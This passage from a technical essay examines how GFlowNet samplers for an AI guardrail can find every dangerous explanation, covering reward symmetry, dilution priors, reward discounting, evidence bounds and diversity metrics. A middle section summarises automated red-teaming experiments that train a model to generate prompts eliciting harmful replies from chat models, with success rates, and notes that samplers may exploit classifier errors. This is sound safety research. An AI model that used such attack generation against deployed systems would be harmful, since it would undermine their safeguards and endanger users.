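Researchers who build graphs with GFlowNets have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) describes a graph in which attaching a new point to any of three existing points gives the same result. Standard training treats these as three different steps, which makes the flow three times too large.

*Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) corrects this bias by adjusting the reward. Three points joined in a line have three labelled versions, depending on which point is in the middle, and a triangle has one. If both shapes have the same reward, an uncorrected sampler that adds one point at a time draws the line three times as often. The correction multiplies each reward by the number of ways to relabel the points without changing the graph, which is two for the line and six for the triangle. The number of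 versions times the correction is then six for both shapes, so the sampler draws them equally often. The program needs only one correction per finished graph, instead of comparing graphs at every step.

There is no such formula for counting the ways to word a sentence. A closer parallel is the problem statisticians call dilution, which arises when they average the predictions of many overlapping models. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) traces the term to the statistician Edward George. In an example from *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021), nine of ten models are nearly identical. If the data support all ten about equally, those nine together receive about nine tenths of the weight.

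The usual remedy is a dilution prior, which gives a reasonable amount of weight to a whole cluster of similar models and then divides it among the members (*The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, 2018). Someone still has to define the clusters. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) lists several of George's suggestions, including measuring the distance between each pair of models. It also describes a comparison in which a dilution prior and a uniform prior gave about equally good predictions but led to very different conclusions about which variables belonged in the model. A similar difference could be serious for a guardrail, because its verdict depends on the weights of individual explanations.

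Another approach, stacking, chooses the weights that make the combined prediction most accurate, and *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes it as immune to duplicates. But the relief-valve and feed-valve explanations predict the same logs, so accuracy on the logs can't determine how much weight each should get.

To merge hypotheses, a guardrail would need a program that detects when two texts state the same hypothesis. Comparing their predictions isn't enough, because two separate dangers can predict the same data and the same harm. If the program treated them as one and gave them a single share of plausibility, it would halve their combined weight. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 stored hypotheses make about 50 million pairs.

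A cheaper method might be to define the prior over claims and use a language model to divide it among wordings:

R(text) = R(claim) × P(text | claim)

The second factor is the probability of choosing this wording to express this claim. These probabilities add up to 1 over all wordings of the claim, so its total reward is correct however many wordings it has. Trajectory balance already divides a diagram's reward in much the same way among the different orders in which it can be built. The program would still have to identify which claim each text makes, and its mistakes would directly change the target.

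### Active Attacks

The *Active Attacks* experiments, which also used test prompts, are the most detailed test of removing the reward for what a sampler has already found. Yun and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the sampler and four small chat models as targets. A classifier judged the replies and sorted harmful exchanges into 11 categories. The reward used an exponential tilt, multiplying the prompt's likelihood under a reference model by exp(toxicity/0.1).

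Lee and colleagues' two-stage method used a replay buffer, but in the examples for the smallest target model, all of its prompts fell into one category, privacy violations. Two reinforcement learning methods also settled on a single category, non-violent crime. The training method evidently affects which category dominates, even when the target model and the classifier stay the same.

The new method also trained for 5,000 steps, but after every 1,000 steps it trained the target to refuse the successful prompts, emptied the replay buffer and restarted the sampler. After the last round, it trained a sampler to imitate the successful prompts from all the rounds. The examples for the smallest target now covered six of the 11 categories.

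The cross-test mentioned earlier, in which each method attacks a target hardened against the other, used 1,024 prompts for the hardening. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over three runs:

| Target model | New method's prompts, target hardened with old | Old method's prompts, target hardened with new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.80% | 0.00% |
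| Gemma-3-4B | 26.17% | 0.65% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.32% | 0.26% |

The 31.28% figure has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain, but the difference is in the same direction for all four targets. The old method looks better when judged by success against the original, unhardened Qwen model, where its prompts succeeded about 91% of the time and the new method's about 77%. But together, the new prompts covered weaknesses that the old ones had missed.

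The prompts collected from the smallest target also helped harden nine larger models, which then resisted 97% to 99% of a mixed set of attacks. When hardened with prompts from the old method, the same models resisted 56% to almost 100%.

Diversity levelled off after five rounds, which Yun and colleagues take as evidence that a few rounds are enough, but it would also level off if the sampler had run out of modes it could reach. Some of the added variety may be spurious, since one of their examples is an ordinary medical question that the classifier counted as dangerous advice. As the real weaknesses lose their reward, exploiting the classifier's mistakes becomes relatively more rewarding. A harm-tilted sampler could drift in the same way toward hypotheses whose harm scores are wrong.

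### Discounting explanations without declaring them false

A guardrail can apply the same idea by recording each dangerous explanation and lowering only the reward that directs the search, which could be

search reward(H) = p(H) × h(H) × d(H)

where the discount d is 1 for a new explanation and, say, 0.01 for one already found. The record keeps the original p × h for each.

In the A to F example, discounting D and E makes C the most common draw, as removing them did, but the estimate still includes all of the harm. The recorded rewards of D and E total 0.00091, and the other hypotheses add 0.00038, which gives the original expected harm of 0.00129. A small discount factor is also safer than zero because the sampler can still return to a discounted explanation and the training loss never includes the logarithm of zero.

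A simple list of known explanations would miss paraphrases. If D has a thousand equally likely wordings and the program discounts only one of them, D loses a thousandth of its weight. Yun and colleagues could rely on the target model to start refusing similar prompts. For hypotheses, engineers would need to train a classifier to recognize the explanations already found in any wording. If the classifier generalized too broadly, the program would also discount new dangers that resemble old ones.

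*Mixture of GFlowNets* uses a classifier to divide each object's reward among several networks, in shares that add up to 1, and trains each network on its own share. The usual rule of choosing a network in proportion to its total reward then recovers the original target. On a grid with 1,024 equally good modes, each of four trained networks covered only some of the modes, but the mixture covered all of them almost evenly.

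Dall'Antonia and colleagues train a second network on the remaining reward, which requires no classifier. If the first network accounts for 60% of D's reward, the second still gets the remaining 40%. This keeps half-learned explanations from disappearing, but wordings that the first network has missed keep all their reward, and the second network may mostly sample those.

Discounting is unnecessary when one explanation is already enough to veto the action. It is useful when the explanations found so far fall below the veto threshold, when investigators have ruled some of them out with new data, or when engineers are building a library of explanations for later actions.

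### Training loss and evidence bounds

A low training loss on the sampler's own draws doesn't mean the search has worked, as the sampler that produced only A, B and C showed. Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that when this loss is zero, the network's implied reward is correct for every object it can produce and zero for every other object, however much the network leaves out. Repeated estimates of the same object's reward also agree perfectly, so checking them for consistency won't reveal that anything is missing.

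The evidence lower bound has almost the same weakness. It is the average of log R(H) − log q(H) over the sampler's own draws, where q(H) is the sampler's probability for H, and it can't exceed log Z. An otherwise perfect sampler that misses a tenth of the target's weight has a bound only 0.105 below log Z. For the sampler that produces only A, B and C, every draw gives −7.88, although the true log Z is −6.65. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* warns that a high bound doesn't imply that a sampler has captured all the important modes.

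The evidence upper bound averages the same quantity over correct draws from the target and can't fall below log Z. If the sampler gives D and E a probability of one in a billion each, the upper bound is about 14 above log Z, which is easy to notice. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends the upper bound for detecting missed modes. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) cautions against comparing samplers of molecular shapes by the lower bound, and describes the gap between the two bounds as a useful measure of fit.

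*Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) notes that the upper bound, like the forward KL, requires unbiased samples from the target. Even in Blessing and colleagues' benchmark, only five of the twelve kinds of target came with correct samples. The best samples found so far can't substitute for correct ones, because they leave out the modes that nobody has found.

### Counts, distances and categories

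Counting known modes is the clearest measure when the full list is available, as on the wheat task with its 1,024 best combinations. Nobody has such a list for real hypotheses. A count is also a poor guide to how often the sampler produces each mode. *Mixture of GFlowNets* counts every mode that any network has found at any time during training, including modes that the network later stops producing.

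Blessing and colleagues also propose a score for how evenly the draws spread over known modes. It is 0 if all the draws fall into one mode and 1 if every mode gets an equal share. The basic version does not suit a harm-tilted sampler, which should draw D more often than E, but they describe a variant for modes of unequal weight.

One popular accuracy score can be computed without a list of modes. *Local Search GFlowNets* (2023) divides the average reward of the sampler's draws by the average reward under the target, and caps the result at 100%. In the A to F example, a sampler that produces only D has an average reward of 0.00081, compared with 0.00056 for a perfect sampler, so it scores 100% despite missing everything else.

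The usual diversity score for text is the distance between embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), but it did not detect the clustering in Yun and colleagues' tests. Their alternative, categorical distance, is approximately the probability that two randomly chosen prompts fall into different categories. It is 0 if all the prompts concern privacy and about 0.83 if they are spread evenly over six categories. It is 0.19 if 90% concern privacy and the other five categories have 2% each.

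Categorical distance requires someone to choose the categories in advance, and it treats all the dangers inside a category as the same. If "explosion" were one category at the plant, a sampler could find one cause of explosions and miss five others without the score showing it. Prompts that the classifier labels harmless form a twelfth category. A sampler that fails half the time therefore scores about 0.5 even if all its successes fall in the same category, so the score is informative only alongside the success rate.

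Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Flow of Reasoning*, train a language model to find several solutions to the same puzzle. They count the correct solutions that differ in meaning, and measure what share of a method's solutions the other methods missed. The second measure would suit a guardrail because it doesn't require a complete list of dangerous explanations. If one sampler finds 50 dangerous explanations, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total number that exist is 50 × 40 / 20, or 100. But this assumes that the samplers miss things independently. If both find the same easy explanations, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

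### Hypotheses that people have written

The most practical test is probably to withhold some dangerous explanations written by people, then compare the probability the sampler gives each one with its reward. Engineers can make this comparison for any written hypothesis. If the sampler gives D a probability of one in a billion, log R(H) − log q(H) is 13.6 for D. The learned log Z is −7.88 for a sampler that has found only A, B and C, so the mismatch is obvious even though D has never been drawn.

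If the sampler spreads an explanation's probability evenly over a thousand wordings, the withheld wording gets only a thousandth of it, and the explanation can look missed when it isn't. The program should add up the probabilities of many paraphrases or, if the explanation ought to be common, look for any version of it in a large number of draws.

The test also depends on keeping the withheld explanations out of training, which is difficult if the sampler starts as a language model trained on most published accident reports. Engineers could use reports written after the model's training data ends, or ask safety specialists to write new ones. Even if the sampler finds all 20 withheld explanations in a small test, it could still miss up to about 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the kinds of explanation that people think to write down, so it gives no estimate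 for catastrophes that nobody has imagined.
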